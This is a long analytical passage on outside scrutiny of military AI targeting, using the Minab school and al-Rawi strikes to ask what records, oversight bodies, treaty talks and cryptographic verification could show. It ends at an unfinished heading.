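An army can keep its assurance case up to date without showing it to anyone outside the army. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, distinguishes between internal and external transparency in her 2025 paper *Through a Glass, Darkly*. Internal transparency is what a military's own operators and commanders can know about how a system works. External transparency is openness to outsiders, such as the public, other states or independent experts.

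Marijan illustrates the gap between them with Israel's use of AI to generate targets in Gaza. Israel has said that humans remain involved in selecting targets but has released little about how the systems work, and this assurance has not satisfied Israel's critics. Marijan doubts that outside bodies will be able to evaluate or certify military AI in the near term, and hopes instead for "translucency" in the uses that matter most to global security.

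To be useful, a translucent system would have to let outsiders find out at least whether the military used AI, for what task, how it had been tested for that task, who approved it, and what the military did after somebody was harmed. In two recent American strikes, outsiders have struggled to establish even whether the military used AI.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including those of at least 123 children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths.

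Outsiders could establish much about the Minab school strike without the Pentagon's help. Weapons analysts examined fragments from the site and identified a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the neighboring military base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

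AI's role is much harder to establish. People suspected early on that AI was involved because US forces had hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that the targeting data were out of date. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the finding of US responsibility with two sources and also reported a probable intelligence error. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old data showed that the military had not taken all feasible precautions. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, written a few months later, still treats old intelligence "rather than AI itself" as the likely cause.

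In September, officials who had worked on the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that both had contributed. By their account, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they did.

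These two explanations are compatible. Old data would explain how the school got onto the list, and misplaced trust in Maven would help explain why nobody removed it. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may well be correct. If nobody had set Maven to check the age of the intelligence, its failure to do so was not a malfunction. But in that case the staff were relying on a claim about the software that nobody had made or tested. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since given Maven the ability to look for such inconsistencies.

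The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account. It reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The warnings may have been in another system, or other people may have seen them. The difference matters because an army that ignores warnings needs different remedies from one that waits for warnings its software was never designed to give.

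The officials also blamed staff cuts and the rush to finish the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site, although it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

All public information about AI's role in this strike comes from anonymous sources. The number of news reports adds little. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, for example, repeat the Bloomberg findings, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

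The government's position has changed. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, then said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's inquiry, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In July he told Fox News that nobody might ever be able to say what happened. Yet an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

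The inquiry began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon says it is continuing. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, although nobody had made a final decision. The Pentagon has apparently not released the report since.

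In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", which doesn't address the evidence. The mission could reach this conclusion without knowing what Maven did, because the duty to verify a target is the same with or without software.

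### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three Americans. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, heard noise overhead and stepped outside. A missile hit a car beside him and killed him, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

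The newspaper investigated al-Rawi's death with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the US military has accepted that it unintentionally killed him. The military sent his family a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025, which did not mention the circumstances. *Civilian Casualties*, an entry in Airwars' database, notes that a US-led coalition report admitted two civilian deaths from that day without saying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. It also records that one source listed al-Rawi among a militia's "martyrs", though most said he belonged to no armed group.

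The evidence that the military used AI in the strikes comes from Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, who told Bloomberg shortly afterwards that it had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". This was apparently the first time the US military had said so publicly about particular strikes.

When the two organisations asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. Airwars reads the second answer as an admission that the military cannot tell whether any specific strike relied on AI. But the quoted words concern only whether this strike was one of the 85. They are still odd, because Moore was talking about strikes on a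 single night, and the military presumably has a list of them.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says that none so far has examined the technology behind the choice of target. If the investigators never asked about AI, they would have found no indication of it even if someone had used it, so such a finding doesn't show whether anyone did.

The United States killed al-Rawi, and an official said computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes that night. It is unknown whether software had anything to do with the car, so the question mark in Airwars's headline seems right. Airwars also reports that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq, but the figure comes without a definition of accuracy and can't show what happened in one strike.

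This is what outsiders can say about the two cases:

| Question | The school in Minab | Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi |
|---|---|---|
| Did the military use AI? | Yes, according to unnamed officials | Yes for that night's strikes in general, according to Moore, but unknown for this one |
| For what task? | Combining data and preparing the target list. Some staff also expected it to check the intelligence. | Finding possible threats in images |
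| How had anyone tested it for that task? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who approved it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What did the military do after the harm? | Opened an inquiry, which it has not released | Investigated internally and sent condolences. The family says it received no payment. |

### The records that would settle it

In al-Rawi's case, the most useful record would be the target file for the car, if it shows how the military first noticed the car. If an informant named the car and nobody ran image software on it, AI played no part in choosing it. If the file instead begins with software marking the car on a drone image, an investigator would want the image, the software version, the score and the name of whoever confirmed the mark. The military would also need to match its list of the night's strikes to the targets Moore had in mind, which might take only a phone call to her.

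The school requires more documents:

- The database entry for the site, with the date of its last review, and the analyst's note from 2019.
- Maven's log for the site, showing what data it received, what it recommended, which warnings it displayed and who dismissed them.
- The specification and test results for Maven as it was on 28 February, to establish whether checking the age of intelligence was one of its functions.
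- The training material for Centcom's staff, which may explain why some of them thought it was.

None of these is source code. The log would probably show whether the Bloomberg or the CNN account is right, at least about Maven, and the specification would show whether Palantir's denial is fair.

Some of the records may not exist, though keeping them is clearly possible. In 2025, after al-Rawi's death, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images for the US military, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure followed each product into the target file, and the form for assessing civilian harm had a box for it, a spokesperson could answer the question in minutes.

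A yes or no wouldn't be useful for long, because if every target passes through Maven, the answer will always be yes. The form would have to record whether software found the target, ranked it, checked it or only displayed it. Marijan wants records from the operators, commanders and legal advisers involved, kept in a way that supports "independent review, not just internal record keeping".

### Who can look

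Congress has strong formal powers to demand reports, withhold money, issue subpoenas and read classified documents. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told members in May that he was committed to transparency about the Iran school strike. In July, lawmakers complained that they still had not received an investigation that the Pentagon had reportedly finished in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent (2026). They publicly demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The demand extends beyond the opposition. Mark Esper, a defence secretary in Trump's first term, has said that the country should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

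The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation isn't complete, and the 30 days would not begin until it was, so a fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. The Senate's draft would also try to compel the release of this report and others on civilian harm. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) finds important gaps in senators' broader proposals on military AI.

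Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But the Democrats won both chambers and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee majorities generally control subpoenas, so Congress may soon be able to subpoena the evidence. Its access would then have depended on an election, which is a poor basis for routine oversight.

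A legislature also has to be able to check what the government tells it. In May 2018 the British government told Parliament that its forces had killed one civilian in eastern Syria two months earlier. Dyke and Graham-Harrison, writing for the Guardian, found that the strike was missing from the civilian casualty records of Britain's allies and from a list of British attacks that had killed militants, although it had targeted three fighters. Parliament had received a claim without evidence, and reporters could test it only because other records existed.

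Britain publishes some details of its strikes. An entry in *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria* records that on 21 April 2024 two Typhoons destroyed a rocket launcher in northwest Iraq with one Paveway IV bomb. The entry doesn't include whether software helped find the launcher. Since the government already names the bomb, it could probably add this without much risk.

Auditors mostly examine programmes rather than individual strikes. The US Government Accountability Office can read classified material and often publishes an unclassified version of its findings. For instance, it reported that oversight was weaker after the Pentagon's test office shrank, without revealing how to defeat any weapon. The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate a particular strike, but works inside the department. By law, the defence secretary can stop an inquiry that requires access to sensitive operational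 plans or intelligence, and an inquiry into targeting would almost certainly require both. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress.

Courts can question witnesses and order people to produce documents, so they are well suited to settling disputes about logs, but American courts rarely take such cases. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), a federal appeals court declined to review a drone strike in Yemen because it considered such decisions a matter for the president and Congress. American courts would probably decline to hear cases brought by families from Minab or al-Qaim for the same reason.

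The New York Times obtained more than 1,000 American assessments of civilian harm through information requests, even though the US Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material. Airwars learned from such documents that the military wasn't examining the role of technology. Britain's exemption for defence applies if disclosure would do harm and the public interest favours withholding the information. Both countries' laws give access only to existing records, so a request can't reveal whether software marked the car in al-Qaim if nobody wrote it down.

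Journalists have carried out most of the scrutiny in both cases. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen people, and the Associated Press reconstructed the attack on the school from video, human rights reports and interviews. These methods work well for establishing what happened on the ground, but reporters depend on officials to learn what happened inside the software. Readers can't check those officials' accounts, and the officials may have their own reasons to emphasise one cause. Someone who opposed the staff cuts might stress those, and a commander might prefer to blame the database.

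### What public registers leave out

Several governments keep public lists of the AI they use, but these lists largely exclude defence:

| Register | Treatment of defence |
|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| US federal inventories of AI uses | The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses |
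| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Departments can leave out tools for reasons such as national security |

Citizens can more easily look up a tool that sorts benefit claims than one that helps select targets, even though targeting errors can kill people.

The exemptions exist because a complete list would show an enemy where an army is investing. But the EU already has a compromise for police and border control. Authorities register their high-risk systems in a restricted part of the database that only certain officials can read. A defence ministry could keep a similar register and publish only the number of systems in each category, such as maintenance, surveillance and targeting. This wouldn't reveal how well any of them work, but a legislature would at least know which systems to ask about.

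### The case for secrecy

Militaries have a real security reason to keep some details of their AI systems secret. *Through a Glass, Darkly* warns that revealing too much about how a system works could help attackers poison its data or interfere with it. In the paper's invented drone example, tarpaulins hid most of the enemy's vehicles from the software. If the army published that weakness, an enemy could defeat an expensive system with cheap tarpaulins. The danger could last for years if later versions had the same flaw.

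The argument is much stronger for some information than for the rest:

| Information | What an enemy could do with it | A reasonable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in which software misses targets | Hide | Cleared reviewers, until the military fixes or retires the software |
| How often it mistakes civilians for targets | Perhaps stage an incident | Cleared reviewers, and the public in rounded form |
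| Number of test cases, scoring rule and pass mark | Guess what the testers overlooked | The public, with some omissions |
| Which office tested it and which approved it | Very little | The public |
| Whether AI contributed to a past strike | Learn that the capability exists | The public, once the inquiry is over |

In al-Rawi's case, Moore had already announced the capability, so confirming its use in one strike would have revealed little more. Some of Maven's weaknesses are also public. Airwars mentions that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and any army that has faced it will have looked for other weaknesses.

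The usual proposal for information that must stay secret is to let people with security clearances, such as committee staff, auditors or independent scientists, examine it on the public's behalf. The public then has to rely on these reviewers much as a general relies on the testers. *Through a Glass, Darkly* cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who ask whether the people expected to provide oversight have the motivation, skills and connections to do it. A senator with a clearance but little time may lack the skills to assess the documents, and usually can't show them to a statistician. Reviewers should therefore publish who they are, what they asked to see and what the military refused, even if they can't publish what they read.

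Another proposal is to publish a redacted version. The Pentagon has come close to doing this for an attack in the same war, in which an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted. It has not been made public, but officers briefed the soldiers' families on it in person, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The families also received a copy with more than 50 pages entirely blank, according to Associated Press' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

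The report concludes that "every effort was made" to protect the soldiers, but it also contains sworn statements from soldiers who described shortcomings in the port's defences. Some of these statements conflict with the conclusion, so readers can question it using the Army's own evidence, despite the blank pages. Several relatives were unhappy with the briefings, but they received far more than al-Rawi's family did. The comparison has limits, since this was an attack on American troops and not a possible American war crime. The case still shows that secrets about radar and air defence need not prevent an army from sharing a report.

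Delaying publication can also protect secrets, provided the release date is set in advance. A sensible rule might be to release test results two years after the military retires a software version, unless a cleared reviewer confirms that its successor has the same weakness. The reported plan for the Minab report instead tied the release to an election and left the timing to officials whom the report might embarrass. The military also has less reason for delay once the fault is gone. If Palantir's new checks work, an enemy would gain little from learning that Maven lacked them in February.

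Finally, a military could disclose its methods without its results. The Pentagon already does this in general terms by publishing its manual for testing AI. For a particular system, it could publish how many cases the testers used, in which conditions, and what counted as a pass. The public could then debate whether, say, a 2 per cent error rate on civilian vehicles should count as a pass, and notice if nobody had tested the system at night. The public still wouldn't know whether the system passed, but a cleared reviewer could confirm whether it did. A cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed results could later show that nobody had altered them.

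### Transparency about the wrong thing

Baggiarini (2024) thinks the demand for algorithmic transparency is misguided. Writing about AI in decisions to go to war, she argues that people who make this demand overlook how algorithmic reasoning conceals things through political and organisational practices, including anonymity and fragmentation. She expects AI-enabled decisions about war to undermine democratic legitimacy.

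The case of the school in Minab supports her diagnosis. Nobody could have found the analyst's 2019 note by reading Maven's code, because the note was in another system. The code also wouldn't have shown why Centcom's staff expected warnings, or that their expectations differed from the contract. Responsibility was divided among a vendor, a one-person team and the people in charge of a database and a target list.

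But fragmentation is also a reason to want the records. An inquiry that collected the database entry, the note, the log and the training material would reassemble most of what the organisation had scattered. Ananny and Crawford make a similar point when they propose looking across systems, including the people in them, as well as inside them. Baggiarini's argument is therefore a strong objection to publishing algorithms but a much weaker one to publishing the justification for using them. It is also a warning that a defence ministry could release a lot of technical material and still leave the public unable to find out who had checked the target.

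A government can also be open in a way that reassures people without informing them. Tate gives the example of American Airlines' publicity for the Boeing 737 Max. The airline's president and the crew's relatives were on the first flight, which was good evidence that they believed the aircraft was safe. But they would also have boarded if the repair had been bad and they hadn't known.

The American aviation regulator had done better a few months earlier by publishing the changes it proposed to require, inviting comments, and answering them when it issued the final order. Most passengers never read any of this, but pilots and engineers could read it and object before the aircraft flew again. A statement that a human is always in charge of a military AI system is closer to the airline's publicity than to the regulator's order, unless it comes with something a sceptic can check.

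## Scrutiny between states

A foreign government has less access to a military justification than the country's own public, but sometimes has more reason to want it. Suppose the army in the invented drone example patrols a border. With the traffic assumed earlier, its software marks about 49 of every 1,000 vehicles in clear weather and about 121 in blowing dust, although the number of military vehicles is the same. A dust storm across the border therefore looks like a mobilisation on the army's screens. If a commander responds by sending tanks forward, the neighbour will see real tanks and may send its own.

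A neighbouring state would have less to fear from an army's AI software if it knew that the army had approved the software only for clear weather. The army's assurance case includes that limit and the test results behind it. But disclosing the limit would also let the neighbour plan to move its tanks in bad weather, when the software is not approved for use.

States have other reasons to examine each other's military AI. They may want to know whether another state's weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. A state also benefits if other militaries have fewer accidents, particularly near its own ships, aircraft and citizens.

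These purposes need different evidence. A lawyer would look at the error rate on civilian vehicles in each condition. An engineer trying to prevent accidents would want the list of known failures and the tests that exposed them, because another army could run the same tests on its own software. In a crisis, a neighbour that hides missile launchers among lorries would want to know what the system is allowed to do without a human decision, how long the human has to decide, and what happens if the drone loses contact. Knowing that the drone finds 92 per cent of military vehicles may do nothing to reassure it.

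In *Trust by Design*, Marijan (2025) considers unintended escalation perhaps the greatest near-term danger of military AI. In her example, an autonomous drone leaves its zone because of a classification error, and the other side mistakes the incursion for the start of an attack. She wants states to share information about decision speeds, escalation controls and limits on autonomy. She cites press reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent roughly 20 seconds on each target that software suggested, but outsiders can't tell how typical this was.

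### What the existing texts require

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. It covers military AI in general, so the drone software would fall under it. It says that endorsing states should use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant ...". They should also test each system for its defined uses throughout its life.

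The word "their" limits the audience to a state's own staff. States do undertake to release appropriate information about how they carry out the declaration, but each decides what is appropriate. An army could therefore comply fully while showing its evidence only to its own auditors. The requirement is still of some use to other states, because an army that cannot audit its own system has no reliable evidence to show them.

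Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, binds the states that have joined the protocol. (The British organisation mentioned earlier is named after it.) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". To do this, a reviewer needs separate results for each condition, because a weapon that relied on the drone software might be lawful in clear weather and unlawful in dust.

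Article 36 of Additional Protocol I doesn't oblige a state to publish its weapons reviews, or even to announce that one took place. Some states have described their procedures publicly, but the reviews themselves mostly stay secret. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Marijan suggests updating Article 36 reviews to check specifically whether a design allows effective human control and whether tests have shown that it does. This would improve the criteria, but each state would still be judging its own weapons.

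It is also unclear which software needs a review. The most recent UN definition describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this is much wider than earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. Those drafts would not have covered a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Read literally, the new wording could include any sensor that can contribute to an autonomous attack, and so might bring that sensor under Article 36. The chair of the talks said the two wordings mean the same thing.

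The drone software could, on Sari's reading, become part of a weapon system if the army's network ever let an autonomous weapon use the software's marks. The combination of sensors and weapons in such a network changes with the circumstances, so a lawyer couldn't know in advance which combination to review. Testers have the same difficulty with agents that choose their own tools.

### Three years of talks in Geneva

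The definition comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an agreement.

The group's draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained a prohibition that would be impossible to apply without evidence. States could not use an autonomous weapon if they were unable to anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Yet the draft asked for hardly any evidence to leave the country:

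- States "should" carry out legal reviews, test their weapons with realistic simulations, and make sure that commanders and operators understand the weapons' limits.
- It encouraged states to exchange their practices for legal reviews, voluntarily and with regard to national security and trade secrets.
- States "must" have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents, but these were internal.

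A state could have done all of this without showing any test results to anyone abroad. Critics objected more to the weakness of the duties than to the lack of disclosure abroad. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, records that a few participants in a January 2026 consultation thought legal reviews, testing and training should be obligations. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, wanted to restore provisions on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and urged caution about relying on simulations.

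The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report, and says the final version removed references to the same four properties. The December draft already lacked them, so either somebody restored them after that or the September session only confirmed an earlier deletion. Traceability is the most serious loss for anyone investigating a strike. But a duty to make weapons traceable would have helped a state's own investigators first, and foreign investigators only if the state chose to share the trace.

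Some requirements remained. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the report's measures against risk depend on a requirement that people can understand an autonomous weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The source, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is an automatic transcript and not an official record.

### The review conference of November 2026

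The report went to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Many states hoped the conference would authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. A group led by Ireland had proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so a single party could block the negotiations.

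*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, and part of his account is second-hand because the talks were closed. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

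The experts were left with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

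Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States largely prefers national controls that respect existing law. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Britain wants to continue working within the CCW. Britain, Japan and South Korea reportedly prefer a non-binding agreement. China supports developing rules by consensus and was reportedly open to a protocol.

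Reports conflict on the positions of France and Germany. Bot Mutiny lists both among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. But РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report that also relies on the Guardian, places them with the states that favoured a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have supported negotiations while hoping for a weaker result, or one of the reports may be wrong.

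Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

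The General Assembly can act by majority. In October, 163 states supported a resolution in its disarmament committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC. The resolution isn't binding, and voting for it doesn't commit a state to accepting a binding treaty. Still, a willing majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, though Russia and the United States would probably stay out. The Assembly has also passed a broader resolution on military AI, 79/239. Marijan says the UN Secretary-General welcomed it as a first step towards assessing the risks.

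About 60 states endorsed the document from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, but Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the one from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. China declined to endorse either document, and the United States declined to endorse the second. The Spanish document did encourage states to share information about national oversight where security permits, while the Political Declaration barely addresses audiences abroad.

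Even a binding treaty built on the December draft would have left each state to judge its own evidence. Annual reporting would be a modest improvement. The CCW's amended protocol on mines and the 1997 landmine treaty both require states to report each year on how they carry them out. The experts could copy this requirement in the next two years and ask each state which test methods it uses, who reviews the results, and how many incidents it investigated.

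### From exchanging policies to inspection

States could also share more information with one another without waiting for a treaty. During the Cold War, they used confidence-building measures, such as announcing exercises and inviting observers, so that routine activity would not look like preparation for war. Marijan lists measures of this kind for AI: national policy papers, a shared glossary, notice of major tests, observers at exercises, and a secure channel for reporting accidents that cross borders. She cites advice from the UN's disarmament research institute to begin with measures that one state can take alone or two can take together.

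In the drone example, openness could increase by these steps:

| Measure | What the army shows | What the other state must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of policies | The rule that an analyst confirms every mark | That analysts follow it |
| Exchange of test methods | The number of vehicles, the weather, and the definition of a wrong mark | Whether the software passed |
| Summary results | 4 of 900 wrong in clear weather, 8 of 100 in dust | That the numbers are genuine |
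| Joint testing | The software at work on the other state's own clips | That the army fields the same version |
| Inspection | The evidence file itself | That the file is complete |

A policy statement is easy to make and is weak evidence that a state follows the policy. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered evidence of how it ensures this. Making such a promise falsely can still cause trouble for a state, because officers who know the stated policy may object to breaking it.

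Sharing test methods probably offers states the best balance of benefit and risk. The methods reveal little about how to fool the software, and an army that has never tested its own systems in dust would have a reason to start after seeing that another army does. This could reduce accidents even if states do not trust each other's test results.

Summary results from a rival, such as a low error rate, are weaker evidence of good software than they appear. An army with bad software might also publish a low error rate, to seem formidable or law-abiding.

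Allies have a practical reason to go further, because their systems work together. If one army's drone sends marks to another army's analysts, the second army needs to know about the dust before it acts on them. In April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States held a trial in which their drones and ground vehicles jointly detected and tracked military targets. These close allies exchanged AI models, which are more sensitive than most test results, and retrained some of them during flight. A wider alliance might not do the same, and even these three might not tell each other about embarrassing failures.

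Marijan expects openness to spread, because pressure will grow on states that stay out. She would model reports on military AI on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms transfers. The Register's record suggests caution about her prediction, since more than 100 states a year reported to it in the early 2000s but far fewer have done so recently. Her earlier paper, *Through a Glass, Darkly*, acknowledges that such disclosure has been inconsistent.

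### Sealing an evidence file

Suppose two rivals agree that an inspector, perhaps from a neutral country, may open the drone army's evidence file in two years, when the software is obsolete. The other side will suspect that the army might alter the file in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment removes this particular suspicion.

The army takes the finished file $F$ and a long random number $r$, and runs both through a public mathematical function $H$ called a hash function:

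$$c = H(r \,\|\, F)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the number $r$ and the file $F$ are joined end to end. The result $c$ is the file's digital fingerprint. With SHA-256, a standard choice, it is always 256 bits long, however large the file is. The army publishes $c$ today. Two years later it gives the inspector $r$ and $F$, and the inspector recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If somebody has changed a single label from "wrong" to "correct", the two will not match.

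The random number keeps the contents secret in the meantime. Without it, if an army sealed only the number of wrong marks, a rival could find that number by computing the fingerprints of all 1,001 possible answers and seeing which one matches. With a 256-bit random number, there are far too many combinations to try.

To cheat, the army would have to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint. The fastest known general method takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. A computer network making a billion trillion attempts a second would need about 11 billion years.

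The inspector can be confident that the file is the one the army sealed. The file may still be false if the army mislabelled the footage or invented it before computing the fingerprint. It may also be incomplete if the testers discarded the 60 worst clips first. And the army could seal ten files from ten different tests and later open only the one with the best results.

Some of these tricks have countermeasures. The army could seal its test plan, including the list of clips, before the test, and number its commitments in a public register so that others would notice if one stayed unopened. No mathematics can stop the army from refusing to open the file, but everyone would know that it had refused.

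If the complete file is too sensitive, the army can seal each of the 1,000 vehicle records separately, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until one is left. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. The inspector can then pick any record and check that it belongs to the sealed set using only that record and about ten fingerprints.

Random checks of this kind catch large frauds better than small ones. Suppose the software made 22 wrong marks and the army falsified ten records to report only 12. An inspector who opens 50 records at random has about a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten false ones, and must open about 260 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. To recognise a false record, the inspector must also check the label against the clip and rerun the software to check the result.

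### Proofs and chips that keep the secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let the army prove a statement about sealed data without opening any of it. For example, it could prove that the sealed software makes at most 12 errors on the sealed clips, according to the sealed labels. In outline, a program translates the whole computation into a huge set of equations, and the army shows that it has numbers that satisfy them. Random checks would almost certainly catch a prover with a wrong answer, and a successful proof reveals nothing about the numbers.

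The proof is only as reliable as the sealed labels, but the army can help by sealing the software before the inspector supplies 1,000 new clips and their correct labels. The army then proves how many clips the sealed software got wrong. This keeps the army from inventing footage or discarding clips. The army would reveal only the total, so the inspector would not learn which vehicles the software misidentified.

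The method works for real models but is slow. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Image models are usually much smaller. If a proof took two seconds per frame and each clip had 300 frames, the army's test would need about a week of computing, which is tolerable. But as of 2026, it is still mainly researchers and start-up companies who work on the method, and no state is publicly known to have used such a proof to show a rival anything about a weapon. A government would also need experts it trusts to check the mathematics and the code.

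Secure hardware is faster, running at close to normal speed, and cloud companies already sell it. Some commercial processors contain a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement giving the fingerprint of the program it ran, and the program can add the fingerprint of the clips and the result.

Attestation signed by a chip suits rivals badly, because the other side has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Russia or China would hardly trust an American one. The army also has physical access to the chip and could tamper with it. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that they could extract the secret keys that make such signatures credible on current Intel and AMD processors, by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory, considerably less than a defence ministry could spend.

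Neither method shows that the sealed software is the version installed on the drones. To check this, an inspector would have to choose a drone at random and read its software's fingerprint with a device that both sides trust. Building such a device may be harder than the cryptography.

### What rivals have shared before

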